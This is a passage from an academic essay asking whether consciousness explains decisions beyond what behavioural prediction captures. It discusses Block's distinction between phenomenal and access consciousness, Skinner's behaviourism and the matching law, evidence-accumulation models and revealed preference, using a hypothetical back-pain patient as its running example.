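# Whether consciousness explains anything about decisions that predicting behaviour leaves out

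## What it would mean for consciousness to explain a decision

Philosophers, psychologists and economists disagree about whether consciousness helps explain how people decide. Some think a choice follows from facts an outsider can observe, such as a person's circumstances and past behaviour, and that once those facts are enough to predict the choice, consciousness has nothing left to explain. Others think that what people feel or are aware of changes what they choose.

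In a hypothetical case, a woman has had lower back pain for six years. Her doctor offers her a supervised exercise programme or an operation, and she chooses the operation. A statistical model had already forecast her choice using only her medical records (age, scans, prescriptions and the pain scores she gave at each visit). Similar models exist. *Predicting Physician Consultations for Low Back Pain Using Claims Data* (Richter, Truthmann and colleagues, 2021) used clinical data and insurance claims from 3,837 people to forecast who would later see a doctor about back pain.

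If asked why she chose surgery, the woman would probably say that the pain had become unbearable and that exercise had never helped. The model made its forecast without any of this information. What does her pain, or her awareness of her own reasons, add to an account of her decision?

A decision here means an agent's selection of one action from several available. Predicting behaviour means forecasting that selection from observable facts about the situation, past choices and their consequences. Explaining the decision means identifying a factor that produced it and stating how the decision would have differed had that factor been different. A good predictor can fail as an explanation. A woman's appointment with an anaesthetist would predict her operation almost perfectly, but cancelling the appointment would not change her mind about wanting the operation.

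Her records also contain information about her experience. A pain score is in the file because she felt something and told a nurse. Pain can also enter a model as a feature of the options. *Preferences of patients with chronic low back pain about nonsurgical treatments* (Morillon, Benkhalti and colleagues, 2022), a choice experiment in Quebec, described treatments by seven attributes, including pain reduction. Predicting her choice from such numbers doesn't show that experience is dispensable, because the numbers may partly reflect what she felt. Alternatively, the damage in her spine may produce both the score and the choice without her experience contributing to either, and the forecast would be just as accurate.

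### Feeling something and having access to it

The word "conscious" has at least two meanings, which the philosopher Ned Block separated in *On a confusion about a function of consciousness* (1995). Phenomenal consciousness is felt experience, or what it is like to be in a state. Block says he cannot define it without circularity, so he gives examples such as seeing, hearing and being in pain. A state is access-conscious if it is available for reasoning, for the rational control of action and for speech. Speech matters least of the three, because Block wants to allow that chimpanzees, which cannot report their states in words, have access-conscious states. The woman's ache is phenomenally conscious. Her belief that exercise has failed is access-conscious if she can use it in weighing her options, whether or not the belief feels like anything.

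Block gives an example of experience without access. Someone deep in conversation realises at noon that a pneumatic drill is digging up the street outside, and has been for some time. On Block's reading, this person experienced the noise all along but gained access to it only at noon. The same might be true of back pain, if someone looks up from an absorbing film and realises that her back has hurt throughout.

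Block drew the distinction to expose a mistaken inference from "blindsight". Some people with damage to the visual cortex say they see nothing in part of their visual field, yet guess well about what is there. They do not use this information unprompted, and a thirsty patient will not reach for a glass of water in the blind area. Several writers had inferred that the function of experience must be to make information usable. But these patients lack access as well as experience, so the missing access could equally explain why they do not use the information. Block allows that losing experience may have caused the loss of access, but argues that blindsight does not show that it did.

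It is disputed whether phenomenal consciousness and access consciousness ever occur separately. *Access and what it is like* (1995), a commentary on Block's article, argued that his drill example does not show that they do, and that on some plausible readings the terms refer to the same thing. Block acknowledged that his case rested on introspection. Amir, Assaf and colleagues (2023), in *Experiencing without knowing*, tried to test the idea experimentally. Participants heard a mixture of sounds, with a faint steady noise underneath in two thirds of the trials. The experimenters switched the other sounds off one at a time until only the noise was left, and asked "Do you hear something?" Then they cut the noise, asked whether the participant had noticed a change, and played two noises, one of which had been in the background.

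In 12.3 per cent of the noise trials across 103 participants, people denied hearing anything and then noticed the noise stop. Only 40 people had enough of these trials to enter the analysis. They picked the right noise roughly 71 per cent of the time (odds of about 2.4 to 1), compared with 50 per cent by guessing. When they had noticed neither the noise nor its end, they did no better than chance. A second experiment tested whether hearing the cut-off alone was enough to identify the noise. People who heard only a 30 to 50 millisecond burst did worse than people in the trials where they had missed the noise but noticed it stop.

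This is only suggestive. The argument depends on the contrast with the trials in which people noticed nothing, because unconscious processing of the noise ought to be the same in both kinds of trial. That comparison is based on 20 people and is barely statistically significant (p = 0.048). It is also possible that people noticed the noise stop in just those trials in which their brains had processed it better. Amir and colleagues concede that they cannot fully rule out unconscious processing.

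Liad Mudrik, a co-author of the noise experiment, no longer treats feeling and access as two types of consciousness. In *On a confusion about there being two types of consciousness*, Mudrik, Faivre and colleagues (2025) argue that they are two conditions that any conscious state must meet. On this view, the unnoticed noise was unconscious until it was accessed. They add that whatever consciousness does for an organism may come entirely from access, and they leave open whether feeling contributes anything. Fitch, Allen and Roskies (2025), in *The evolutionary functions of consciousness*, likewise call the distinction conceptual and allow that feeling and access may be two aspects of a single biological phenomenon.

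The conceptual distinction between feeling and access is enough for studying decisions. Even if the two always occur together, one can ask whether the woman chose surgery because of how the pain in her back felt, or because the information that her back hurt was available to her reasoning.

### Two readings of "a conscious intention caused the act"

Suppose the woman forms a conscious intention to have the operation and rings the hospital. It seems natural to say that her conscious intention caused the call. Mathieson (2024) points out in *Consciousness, Causation, and Confusion* that this could mean either that the intention caused the call and she happened to be conscious of it, or that her being conscious of the intention caused the call. Unconscious intentions can also produce behaviour, so the first reading can be true while the second is false.

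Much of the evidence psychologists cite that conscious thought influences behaviour bears only on the first. Mathieson's main example is a 2011 review by Baumeister, Masicampo and Vohs, which concluded that there is extensive and strong evidence that conscious thoughts cause behaviour. The review included findings that people who imagined themselves using cable television were more likely to have subscribed some months later, and that people who turn a vague goal into a specific plan ("when this happens, I will do that") are far more likely to follow through. Such plans have sometimes doubled or tripled success rates.

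The second finding can be applied to back patients. If an experimenter asks half of a group to adopt the plan "if the pain wakes me three nights running, I will ring the surgeon", and more of that half ring, then the plan made a difference. But the experimenter varied only whether people had a plan, not whether those with a plan were conscious of it. Evidence for the second reading would have to show that people with the same plan behave differently depending on whether they are aware of it. That experiment is much harder to run, and either result would be consistent with the finding about plans.

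The philosopher David Rosenthal (2008) drew a similar distinction earlier, in *Consciousness and its function*, between what thoughts, desires and intentions do for an organism and what their being conscious adds. He argued that their being conscious adds no significant function. He allowed that it might have some effects, but thought they would be too small or too varied to bring a steady benefit. His argument doesn't cover sensations, so it doesn't apply to the woman's pain.

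The two readings are hard to separate for pain. An intention can exist without anyone noticing it, but Block holds that every pain must feel like pain. If he is right, taking away the feeling leaves no pain to cause anything. Mathieson accordingly treats pain as a felt state that makes people avoid things because of how it feels, so long as no other motive interferes. A sceptic will answer that the nerve activity behind the feeling causes all of this avoidance, so for pain the relevant comparison is between the feeling and the nerve activity. It is disputed whether the painfulness of pain is necessary for learning to avoid the place where it happened. According to Fitch and colleagues, if it is necessary, a creature that registered injury but felt nothing would fail to learn this.

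### The difference-making test

All of these claims use the word "cause", and they need some standard for it. List and Menzies (2017), in *My brain made me do it*, propose one that suits questions about action. A factor C causes an outcome E if two conditionals are both true:

- If C were to occur, E would occur.
- If C were not to occur, E would not occur.

The second conditional excludes factors that guarantee an outcome without affecting it. A man who takes a contraceptive pill will not become pregnant, but he would not have become pregnant without it either. List and Menzies also use the example of a flask of boiling water that bursts. The exact arrangement of the molecules at that moment was sufficient for the burst. But a slightly different arrangement would also have burst the flask, provided the water was still boiling, so the boiling made the difference.

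They treat intentions in the same way. If the woman's intention had been present in a slightly different pattern of neural activity, she would presumably still have rung the hospital, but without the intention she would not have. A complete description of her neurons would therefore not show that her intention had no effect. This account makes the intention a cause, but leaves open whether her being conscious of it was also a cause. Jens Jäger's *List and Menzies on High-Level Causation* raises two objections to the account and offers a rival.

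"Would" is a strong word for human choices, which seldom follow from any one factor with certainty. The probabilistic form of the test asks only that C make E more likely:

P(E | C) > P(E | not C)

C raises the probability of E when E is more likely with C than without it. This indicates that C is a cause, and not just a useful predictor, only if the other factors that affect E are the same in both cases. Otherwise the anaesthetist's appointment would count as a cause.

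Now let C be the woman's felt pain and E her choosing surgery. The review *Patients’ perceived needs for medical services for non-specific low back pain* found that patients who preferred surgery tended to have higher pain scores and to have been in pain for longer. That fits the probabilistic form, though patients with worse scores may also differ in other ways, and the scores measure reported pain. The negative conditional looks less likely to hold. In one of the studies reviewed, Franz surveyed patients referred to a neurosurgical clinic, and half would have accepted an operation even without pain if a scan showed an abnormality. Suppose the woman is one of them. She would still choose the operation if she had the same scan but no pain, so by the simple test her pain was not a cause of her choice.

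That verdict may be too quick. Perhaps the pain actually moved her, and the scan would have moved her only if the pain had not. List and Menzies set aside cases with such a backup cause, and say that these cases need a more sophisticated analysis than the two conditionals.

Awareness of reasons requires a different comparison. Suppose the woman wants to be able to pick up her grandson, and this want inclines her towards surgery. Now suppose she had the same want but was unaware of it. If she would still choose surgery, the want helps to explain her decision and her awareness of it does not. In the probabilistic form, the question is whether patients who are aware of such a want choose surgery more often than patients who have the same want just as strongly but are unaware of it.

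Nobody can easily make that comparison, or the one for pain. A drug that stops her back hurting also alters her nerve signals, and probably her sleep and mood. Mathieson acknowledges that, in general, consciousness may be extremely hard to change without also changing other things that affect the outcome.

### The positions in dispute

Behaviourists, most notably B. F. Skinner, hold that the woman's environment and the past consequences of her behaviour are enough to explain why she chose surgery. On a second view, a computation over her earlier choices and the evidence she has is enough, whether or not any of it feels like something. Epiphenomenalists accept that she is in pain and aware of her reasons, but hold that brain processes cause this consciousness, which has no effects. Their opponents hold that her awareness or her pain helped cause her choice, and that without it she might have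 chosen the exercise.

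## The behaviourist case: environment and history explain the choice

Behaviourism began as an objection to introspection, the method many psychologists used to study the mind around 1900. Trained observers reported on their own experience, and the psychologist tried to break the reports down into basic elements. John B. Watson, who studied animals, thought this had failed. In *Psychology as the Behaviorist Views It*, Watson (1913) complained that when a psychologist failed to reproduce a colleague's result, people blamed the failure on that psychologist's untrained introspection, whereas a chemist would have blamed the apparatus or impure chemicals. He doubted that any psychologist could define "sensation" in a way that three others would accept.

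Watson wanted psychology to aim at "the prediction and control of behavior" and to drop all reference to consciousness. He thought a finished psychology would let us predict the response from the stimulus and infer the stimulus from the response. He did not need to claim that animals or people lack experience, because he thought every problem about behaviour would stay the same whether one assumed or denied consciousness anywhere in the animal kingdom.

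Philosophers call Watson's rule methodological behaviourism, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Behaviorism* distinguishes from two stronger doctrines. The rule only limits what psychologists study. A researcher who followed it would record the treatments the woman with back pain had tried and their results, but not her pain, though the pain might still have caused her to choose surgery.

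Analytical behaviourism, whose best-known defender was the philosopher Gilbert Ryle, is a claim about what mental words mean. On this view, to say that the woman wants the operation is to say that she tends to ring the hospital, turn up for scans and turn down the exercise class. Her want cannot be a separate cause of the phone call, because making the call is part of wanting the operation. But translating "wants" into behaviour never gets rid of the mental words. Ringing the hospital shows that she wants surgery only if she believes that hospitals perform it, and "believes" then needs translating too.

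Psychological behaviourism is the form of behaviourism most relevant to explaining decisions because it is about the causes of behaviour, which it locates in the environment. When a hungry rat presses a lever while a light is on and food arrives, the rat becomes more likely to press the lever the next time it is hungry and the light is on. The food is a reinforcement, a consequence that makes the behaviour it follows more likely to recur. B. F. Skinner's radical behaviourism is mainly a version of this view, extended to thoughts and feelings.

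### What Skinner said about private experience

Skinner accepted that people have inner lives, though critics often accuse him of denying it. In *Contingencies of Reinforcement*, Skinner (1969) called it "quite unwise" to leave sensations and thoughts out of psychology because they are hard to observe. When a man tosses a penny into the air, physicists assume he also pushes the earth down slightly, though nobody could measure it. Skinner thought psychologists should likewise assume that events inside the skin follow the same principles as events outside it. In his view, an ache is a stimulus, much like a loud noise, except that nobody else can feel it and the person who has it cannot walk away from it.

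A gymnast turning a handspring responds to many bodily cues without necessarily being aware of them. For Skinner, being aware of them means also responding to them in another way, such as by naming or describing them. People learn to do this because others ask "What are you doing?" and "Why are you doing it?" and reinforce the answers. Skinner concluded that all behaviour is "basically unconscious", because its consequences shape it whether or not anyone notices them. He added that, so far as anyone knew, describing the causes of one's own behaviour did not change how those causes worked.

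This notion of awareness is much closer to Block's access consciousness than to felt experience. It also gives a reason to distrust the woman's account of her choice. Adults can teach a child to tell red from orange because they can see the colours too, but they cannot check the child's private state when they teach "diffidence" and "embarrassment". People therefore learn to describe their inner states only roughly.

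### The case against stopping at an inner cause

Students once watched a hungry pigeon learn to turn clockwise for food and then wrote down what they had seen. Some said that the pigeon expected food, or hoped that turning would bring the food back. Skinner restated their answers without the mental verbs, keeping only what they had observed: food had followed a certain movement, and the pigeon now made that movement more often and more skilfully.

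Skinner objected that such explanations stop too early. Suppose the woman chose surgery because she had given up on exercise. She had presumably given up because she had exercised for years and her back still hurt. Skinner would say that this history explains the choice, and that "she had given up" is only a step towards that explanation. He also counted thinking as a kind of behaviour, so explaining her phone call by her thoughts means explaining one piece of behaviour by another, which needs explaining in turn. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reconstructs the argument, only something that is not behaviour can end the regress, and Skinner thought that this was the environment.

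His other argument, from 1953, grants that the inner state exists and does its job. Take a man who has gone without water, becomes thirsty and drinks. Let E be his environment and history, I his inner state and B his behaviour. If E fixes I, and I fixes B, then E fixes B:

I = f(E) and B = g(I), so B = g(f(E))

A psychologist who knows how drinking varies with hours of deprivation can predict drinking without mentioning thirst. Information about thirst, the middle link between deprivation and drinking, may "throw light on this relationship but can in no way alter it", according to a passage the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes. Skinner hoped to redesign whole societies, so he also cared about what one could change, and anyone who wants to make a man thirsty must still withhold water or feed him salt.

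The woman has never had back surgery, so no past operation can have reinforced her choice. Skinner's answer to this kind of problem was that people also follow rules and instructions. In a foreword to Skinner's book, David Palmer points out that nobody learns to phone a plumber by dialling at random and keeping the digits that work. We look the number up, because following written and spoken instructions has worked for us before. The woman may be taking a surgeon's advice for the same reason.

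Skinner conceded that someone who works out a rule from her own experience, such as "my back is worse on the evenings after I exercise", must be aware of what she did and what followed. He would trace that awareness to her upbringing. But once she has the rule, it can guide what she does next, so awareness is part of the explanation.

### The matching law

The best evidence that behaviour can depend in a simple way on its consequences comes from experiments on repeated choice. In 1961 the psychologist Richard Herrnstein gave pigeons two keys to peck. Each key delivered food on its own schedule: after an interval of varying length a reward became available, and the next peck on that key collected it. As Reed and Kaplan (2011), in *The Matching Law*, describe the result, the share of pecks on a key rose almost perfectly in step with the share of rewards that came from it. In symbols:

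B1/(B1 + B2) = R1/(R1 + R2)

B1 and B2 are the rates of responding on the two keys, and R1 and R2 are the rates of reward obtained from them. If one key yields 40 rewards an hour and the other 20, the law predicts that 40/(40 + 20), or two thirds, of the pecks will go to the richer key. A pigeon that pecks 900 times in the hour should peck the richer key 600 times and the other 300 times, earning one reward per 15 pecks on each. The equation has no term for what the pigeon wants or expects.

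Real animals deviate a little, so researchers usually fit a more general form:

log(B1/B2) = a log(R1/R2) + log b

Here a measures sensitivity, or how strongly choices respond to the reward ratio, and b measures bias towards one side for any other reason. When both equal 1, the equation reduces to the original law. *Within-Session Matching Analyses to Quantify the Effects of Individualized Preferred Interactions* (Taylor, Tevis and Morris, 2026) reports that in work with animals, a is typically about 0.8 and the equation accounts for at least 90 per cent of the variation in choices. With a at 0.8 and no bias, the pigeon above would make about 64 per cent of its pecks on the richer key. Few results in psychology are this regular, and researchers have since found matching in species including flies, mice, rats, monkeys and people, according to *Environmental dynamics impact whether matching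 is optimal*.

People fit the law less well. *Human sensitivity to reinforcement in operant choice*, a reanalysis of 311 data sets from 25 studies, confirmed that people's choices often differ from what the reward rates predict, but attributed much of the gap to how the experiments were run. Taylor and colleagues likewise report that more frequent rewards and added cues bring human choices closer to the law. In *Inferring reward prediction errors in patients with schizophrenia*, though, the control group had a sensitivity of only 0.37 when choosing between two decks. At that sensitivity, rewards of 40 and 20 an hour would draw just 56 per cent of choices to the richer side. The equation still accounted for 80 per cent of the variation, so the rewards did affect choices, but much less than the simple law predicts.

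Matching also depends on the type of task. On Herrnstein's schedules a reward waits until the animal collects it, so occasional visits to the poorer side earn extra rewards. *Matching Behavior as a Tradeoff Between Reward Maximization and Demands on Neural Computation* notes that matching appears consistently on such schedules, where it is the best strategy or close to it. Matching can fail badly on other tasks. *Large-N Rat Data Enables Phenotyping of Risky Decision-Making* fitted the matching equation to rats' choices on a gambling task. The equation explained 39 per cent of the variation among rats without brain injuries, and some of those rats preferred the riskier option.

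The law also assumes that we know what counts as a reward. Taylor and colleagues worked with four children who were indifferent to a therapist's standard praise and commentary. Each child chose between short video clips of interactions, such as tossing a ball back and forth, and the therapist then offered the child's favourites. For three of the four, time spent near the therapist became more sensitive to where the attention was available. The researchers had to infer what would reinforce each child from the child's choices, much as economists do with revealed preference.

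The matching law describes the rates at which an animal chooses each of two options over hundreds of responses. It doesn't predict which key the animal will peck next. The woman decides about her back operation only once, so there is no rate to put into the equation. To apply the law to her, a behaviourist has to assume that the same principles hold where nobody can measure them, as with the penny and the earth.

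### Skipping a link does not make it idle

Skinner's chain argument is valid, but it proves less than he wanted. The composite function g(f(E)) still contains g. A psychologist can leave thirst out of the prediction, but the prediction comes true only because the man gets thirsty. Similarly, someone who knows that pushing the first domino in a row topples the last can ignore the ones between when predicting the result, but the last domino would stay up if one of those were removed.

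An experiment on fruit flies comes close to changing the middle link, the state inside the animal, while keeping the environment the same. Rajagopalan, Darshan and colleagues (2023), in *Reward expectations direct learning and drive operant matching in Drosophila*, let single flies choose between two odours in a Y-shaped arena, and rewarded one odour by using light to activate the flies' sugar-sensing neurons. Ordinary flies soon preferred that odour. The researchers then tested six flies in which they had knocked out a dopamine receptor in the brain cells that represent odours. With the same odours and reward rule, these flies showed no detectable learning. The groups were tiny, but the difference between them was clear (p = 0.0022). Skinner was right that information about the middle link does not alter the relation between environment and behaviour, but damaging the link does alter it.

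A behaviourist can answer that this is a breakdown, and that in an intact animal the environment sets the inner state, so an explanation should still start with the environment. The behaviourist can add that an experimenter who edits a fly's gene is also an outside influence on the fly. Both points are fair, but making them concedes that the inner state helps cause the behaviour. The behaviourist is then left with a preference for studying one set of causes over another, which the premises of the chain argument don't support. If the inner state fixes the behaviour, someone who could measure that state could just as well skip the history. In 1953 psychologists could seldom measure inner states except through behaviour, which was a good practical reason to study history instead, but that reason gets weaker as the measurements improve.

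The regress argument has a simpler flaw. It applies to every cause, because every cause has causes of its own. If the woman's loss of faith in exercise cannot explain her choice until someone explains that loss, then her years of failed exercise cannot explain it until someone explains why the exercise failed. Skinner can reply that it is sensible to stop at the environment because that is all doctors and teachers can change. This is good advice for a therapist, but it doesn't show that inner states explain nothing. The behaviourists Edward Tolman and Clark Hull allowed inner variables between stimulus and response.

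Behaviourists are still right that an inner cause needs some evidence besides the choice it is supposed to explain. "She chose surgery because she wanted it" explains very little if the only evidence that she wanted it is that she chose it.

### The same history, taken differently

A more serious objection is that a person's history may affect him only through how he represents it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of someone repeatedly rewarded for pointing to ice cream. The training has no effect if he doesn't see the thing in front of him as ice cream, or wants to hide from others that it is.

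Two patients with identical medical records could do the same six months of supervised exercise, still be in pain, and choose different treatments. One might conclude that exercise doesn't work for her back and choose surgery, while the other might conclude that she was given the wrong exercises and ask for a different programme.

Skinner replied that seeing something as a deer, or as a friend, is itself something people do, and that it too depends on circumstances and past reinforcement. On a hunting trip where it is important to see a deer, a man may see his friend in the distance as a deer and shoot. So if the two patients interpreted the same six months differently, something earlier in their lives must have differed, such as, perhaps, one of them having had a bad physiotherapist.

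Skinner also distrusted the idea of inner representations. He imagined physiologists discovering that a photographic emulsion on the back of the brain developed into a good picture of whatever the person was looking at. He thought they would celebrate but would have explained nothing, because they would still have to say how the person sees the picture.

The first reply may well be right about where the difference between the patients came from. But the patients still differ internally when they choose, and that difference affects what each would do next, for instance if a friend recommended a new physiotherapist. The emulsion argument works only against representations that someone has to look at, and Tolman's did not need a viewer. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Behaviorism*, he held that animals build up a "cognitive map" of their surroundings, which then determines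 how they respond. He also thought they could learn without reinforcement, which is a problem for anyone who wants to explain behaviour by reinforcement alone.

### Chomsky's objection

In *The Case Against B.F. Skinner* (1971), the linguist Noam Chomsky's main charge was that Skinner had turned a restriction on what theories of behaviour may contain into a supposed discovery about people. Skinner had argued that physics advanced once physicists stopped crediting falling bodies with feelings and purposes, and that psychology should follow. But physicists were right to stop because falling bodies have no feelings or purposes. To borrow the argument, Skinner would have to show that people have none either. An engineer who could observe only the inputs and outputs of an unfamiliar device would naturally propose a theory of its internal states and test it, and Chomsky saw no reason to forbid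 psychologists to do the same.

His best example is language. People constantly produce sentences they have never said or heard. Skinner treated knowledge of a language as a "repertoire" of behaviour that a speaker has acquired, so his account has to explain why a new English sentence belongs to an English speaker's repertoire when a Chinese one does not. Skinner's followers answered that the new sentence resembles familiar ones. Chomsky argued that, so far as anyone knew, only a grammar could specify that resemblance, and a grammar describes internal states of the speaker.

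Skinner rejected the "extreme position" that psychologists must ignore inner events. He thought them a poor place to start, and he preferred principles already tested on animals to guesses about hidden mechanisms. Geologists likewise explain the earth's interior by laws that they have tested only in laboratories. This defence is reasonable, but it makes his position a prediction about which research will succeed, and we have to judge that by the results. His approach did well in animal training and some kinds of therapy. It did badly with language, because the explanation depended on the word "similar", and nobody could say what that meant without describing something inside the speaker.

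### Inner states without consciousness

None of these objections gives consciousness a role in explaining decisions. The engineer's device has internal states, but nobody supposes that it feels them. A fluent speaker follows rules of grammar that she could not state. Even explaining the choices of Rajagopalan and colleagues' flies seems to require an inner variable. Ordinary flies approximately followed the matching law, but a rule of repeating rewarded choices and switching after unrewarded ones predicted their behaviour poorly. The researchers' explanation is that connections in the fly's brain change according to an expected reward, a running average of past rewards weighted towards recent ones. They could test this without deciding whether a fly is conscious.

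Skinner credited Freud with showing that mental activity does not require consciousness. The psychologists who replaced behaviourism with theories of information processing largely agreed. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes the irony that defenders of consciousness now accuse these psychologists, too, of neglecting experience.

One objection to behaviourism does concern feeling. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an imaginary creature that behaves and reacts internally exactly as if it were in pain, but feels nothing. If such a creature is possible, a complete account of pain behaviour leaves out the painfulness of pain. It doesn't follow that the painfulness affects what anyone chooses, because the creature would make the same choices as someone in pain. The entry says only that it is "tempting" to suppose that felt qualities influence attention, arousal and learning.

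## Decisions as computation over choices and evidence

Since the late 1930s, psychologists and economists have developed two mathematical accounts of choice that leave out experience. In evidence accumulation, the brain adds up evidence over time and commits to an option when the total reaches a threshold. In revealed preference, an economist observes what someone chooses from various sets of options and infers how she ranks them. Unlike the matching law, both accounts use a quantity that nobody can see in the behaviour, a running total of evidence in the first and a utility in the second. Whether such quantities describe anything inside the person is disputed.

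### Adding up evidence to a threshold

An adult takes nearly half a second to decide that 4 is smaller than 5, according to Edge's *The Universal Algorithm For Human Decisions*. The time varies from about 300 to 800 milliseconds even when the same digit appears, and people occasionally press the wrong button. They are faster and make fewer mistakes when comparing 1 with 5. The essay attributes all this to noise in the nervous system. Neurons fire partly at random, so when a 4 appears, some of them respond as if it were a 3 or a 5. The brain would often be wrong if it relied on a single instant, and it becomes more accurate by adding up the signals for longer.

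In the 1940s the statistician Abraham Wald worked out when to stop collecting evidence and choose between two hypotheses, A and B. After each observation, his sequential probability ratio test multiplies the odds on A by the probability of that observation if A is true, divided by its probability if B is true. The test ends when the odds reach an upper or lower threshold. No other procedure with the same error rates needs fewer observations on average. Alan Turing used much the same idea at Bletchley Park, where some German messages gave only faint clues to the underlying code.

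Suppose the woman with back pain wants to know whether exercise is useless for her (A) or helps (B). Assume that two thirds of her weeks will be bad if exercise is useless and one third if it helps. Each bad week then doubles the odds on A, and each good week halves them. If she starts at even odds, then after b bad weeks and g good ones:

odds on A = 2^(b − g)

She will give up on exercise when the odds reach 19 to 1, a probability of 95 per cent. Having four more bad weeks than good gives odds of only 16 to 1, but having five more gives 32 to 1, so she stops at five. Eight bad weeks and three good ones would be enough, for example. If she also stops when she has had five more good weeks than bad, she will reach the right answer about 97 per cent of the time, after 14 weeks on average.

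She could save time by settling for odds of 3 to 1. A surplus of two weeks would then be enough. She would finish in under four weeks on average, but she would be wrong one time in five. Better evidence would improve both speed and accuracy. If each week's evidence favoured one hypothesis by 4 to 1, she could keep the threshold of 19 to 1, finish in about five weeks and be right more than 98 per cent of the time.

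For quick decisions psychologists often use a continuous version, the drift diffusion model, in which evidence arrives in a stream. The running total x changes in each brief moment by

dx = v dt + s dW

Here v is the drift, the average rate at which evidence favours the correct option, and s is the size of the random noise dW. The person responds when x reaches a threshold at +a or −a. The starting point is zero for someone with no leaning, and closer to one threshold for someone who expects that answer or stands to gain more from it. With a starting point of zero, the model predicts:

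probability of a correct choice = 1/(1 + e^(−2av/s²))

average decision time = (a/v) × tanh(av/s²)

The function tanh rises from 0 towards 1 as its input grows. If s, v and a are all 1, with time in seconds, the person is right 88 per cent of the time and takes 0.76 seconds on average. Doubling the drift, as an easier comparison might, raises accuracy to 98 per cent and cuts the time to 0.48 seconds. Doubling the threshold instead gives the same 98 per cent, but takes 1.93 seconds. Distinguishing an easy problem from a cautious person therefore requires response times as well as accuracy. The model also predicts the whole spread of response times, including a long tail of slow ones. It has no term for awareness, so it doesn't specify when, if ever, a person becomes aware of having chosen.

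### What the monkeys' neurons did

These equations could fit behaviour perfectly without describing anything in the brain. The best-known evidence that they describe something there comes from experiments in which monkeys watch a patch of moving dots. Some of the dots drift together to the left or right while the rest move at random, and the monkey reports the direction by looking towards one of two targets.

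In 2002, Jamie Roitman and Michael Shadlen published recordings from neurons in the lateral intraparietal area, a region of the parietal cortex involved in directing the eyes. When a monkey was going to choose the target a neuron responded to, that neuron's firing rate climbed as the monkey watched the dots. As expected of a running total with a fixed threshold, the rate climbed faster when more of the dots moved together and reached roughly the same level just before the eyes moved, however strong the motion was.

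These neurons follow the total, but they may not produce the choice. In 2016 Leor Katz and colleagues temporarily silenced the same area and found no measurable effect on how well monkeys judged the dots. Silencing an area that responds to visual motion did impair their judgements. By the difference-making test, this counts against the parietal neurons being a cause, unless other areas compensated for the loss. Danique Jeurissen and colleagues (2022) did find an effect of silencing the area, but the monkeys compensated for it. *No Central Executive?* (Chandrasekaran, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) contrasts the classic picture, in which areas with distinct functions pass information forward, with more recent findings that many areas form a decision together. Accumulation may well describe the whole process accurately even if no single area carries it out.

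### Does the brain have a decision stage?

In *Sensorimotor Mechanisms of Decisions and Actions* (2025), since published in the *Journal of Cognitive Neuroscience*, the neuroscientist Thomas James thinks the search for a decision stage is misguided. He rejects the usual picture in which the brain senses, then thinks, then acts, and argues that experiments on decisions build in this order. The experimenter shows something and waits for a button press, so the results look like a sequence whatever the brain is doing. Someone choosing from a restaurant menu, by contrast, moves her eyes dozens of times, and each movement selects one place to look and changes what she sees next.

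In Indiana University's *We do not have a decider in our brain*, James grants that talk of decisions describes human behaviour well, but he thinks the brain could produce such behaviour without a process for deciding. He compares it to a robot that followed walls without a map or a rule for doing so. The robot had only simple reflexes, such as turning towards a target it detected and backing away from a collision. It did not normally follow walls, but it began to when its designers put the targets in small alcoves along them.

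The robot shows that behaviour can look strategic without coming from an inner strategy, but not that human choices lack one. This part of the objection is also fairly weak against evidence accumulation, which doesn't require a separate stage. The parietal neurons that seemed to add up evidence about the dots are in an area that helps direct the eyes. James also excludes tasks that involve long reasoning, so the argument hardly applies to someone who spends months weighing up an operation.

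His more radical claim is that decisions never cause actions. He uses "decision" for something private and mental, whereas here it means selecting an action. He accepts that the brain selects actions but denies that the mental event we call deciding has any part in it. When someone steps on a sharp object, nerve activity causes both the pain and the scream. Anaesthetising the foot prevents both, but this doesn't show whether the pain caused the scream, because the anaesthetic removes the nerve activity along with the pain.

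James therefore relies on an analogy from the philosopher Daniel Dennett. An object's centre of gravity is an abstract description of how its mass is arranged. Nobody can move it except by moving the object or its parts, so James infers that it cannot cause anything physical. He argues that decisions are descriptions of neural activity in the same way.

This seems to me the weakest part of his case.

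A loaded bus may tip over on a bend because its centre of gravity is too high, when a lower one would have kept it upright. The height of the centre of gravity passes List and Menzies's test for a cause, even though it exerts no force of its own. A decision could make a difference in the same way, as a feature of neural activity. James would need a further argument to show that it does not.

### From choices to a ranking

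Evidence accumulation needs at least a guess about what goes on inside the chooser. The economist Paul Samuelson wanted a theory of consumers that needed no such guess. Earlier economists had often treated utility as a quantity of satisfaction, which nobody could measure. In 1938 Samuelson proposed to start from choices and require only that they be consistent. His requirement, now known as the weak axiom of revealed preference, is in its simplest form:

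If a person chooses x when y is available, she never chooses y when x is available.

Suppose an economist could offer the woman every combination of surgery, exercise and injections. She picks surgery whenever it is available, and exercise over injections. These choices satisfy the axiom. To recover a utility function, the economist counts how many of the other options each treatment beats in a straight choice between two:

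u(surgery) = 2, u(exercise) = 1, u(injections) = 0

From every set of options, she chooses the one with the highest number. If she had picked surgery over exercise, but then picked exercise when a third option was added, no fixed set of numbers could describe her choices this way.

The weak axiom is enough here because the economist sees her choices from every set. Someone who saw only her choices between pairs might find that she picked surgery over exercise, exercise over injections, and injections over surgery. No two of these choices conflict under the weak axiom, but together they form a cycle, so no ranking fits them. Economists use a stronger axiom to rule out such cycles.

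The numbers 100, 7 and 0 would serve as well as 2, 1 and 0, because only their order matters. Choices between gambles reveal more than this order. Clarke, in *Functionalism and the Role of Psychology in Economics*, imagines Eve, who has a utility of 100 for hearing an Aerosmith song and 80 for a Beyoncé song, and who thinks the top card of a deck has a 25 per cent chance of being a diamond. A gamble that gives her Beyoncé on a diamond and Aerosmith otherwise has an expected utility of 0.25 × 80 + 0.75 × 100 = 95. The reverse gamble has an expected utility of 85, so Eve will prefer the first if she always maximises expected utility.

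Enough choices of this kind determine the relative sizes of the gaps between her utilities, but the zero and the unit are still arbitrary, as on a temperature scale. A listener who is mildly pleased by both songs and one who is overwhelmed by them could make the same choices. The actual woman with back pain has made only one choice, which shows that she ranked surgery above exercise but not why.

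### Gul and Pesendorfer's dilemma

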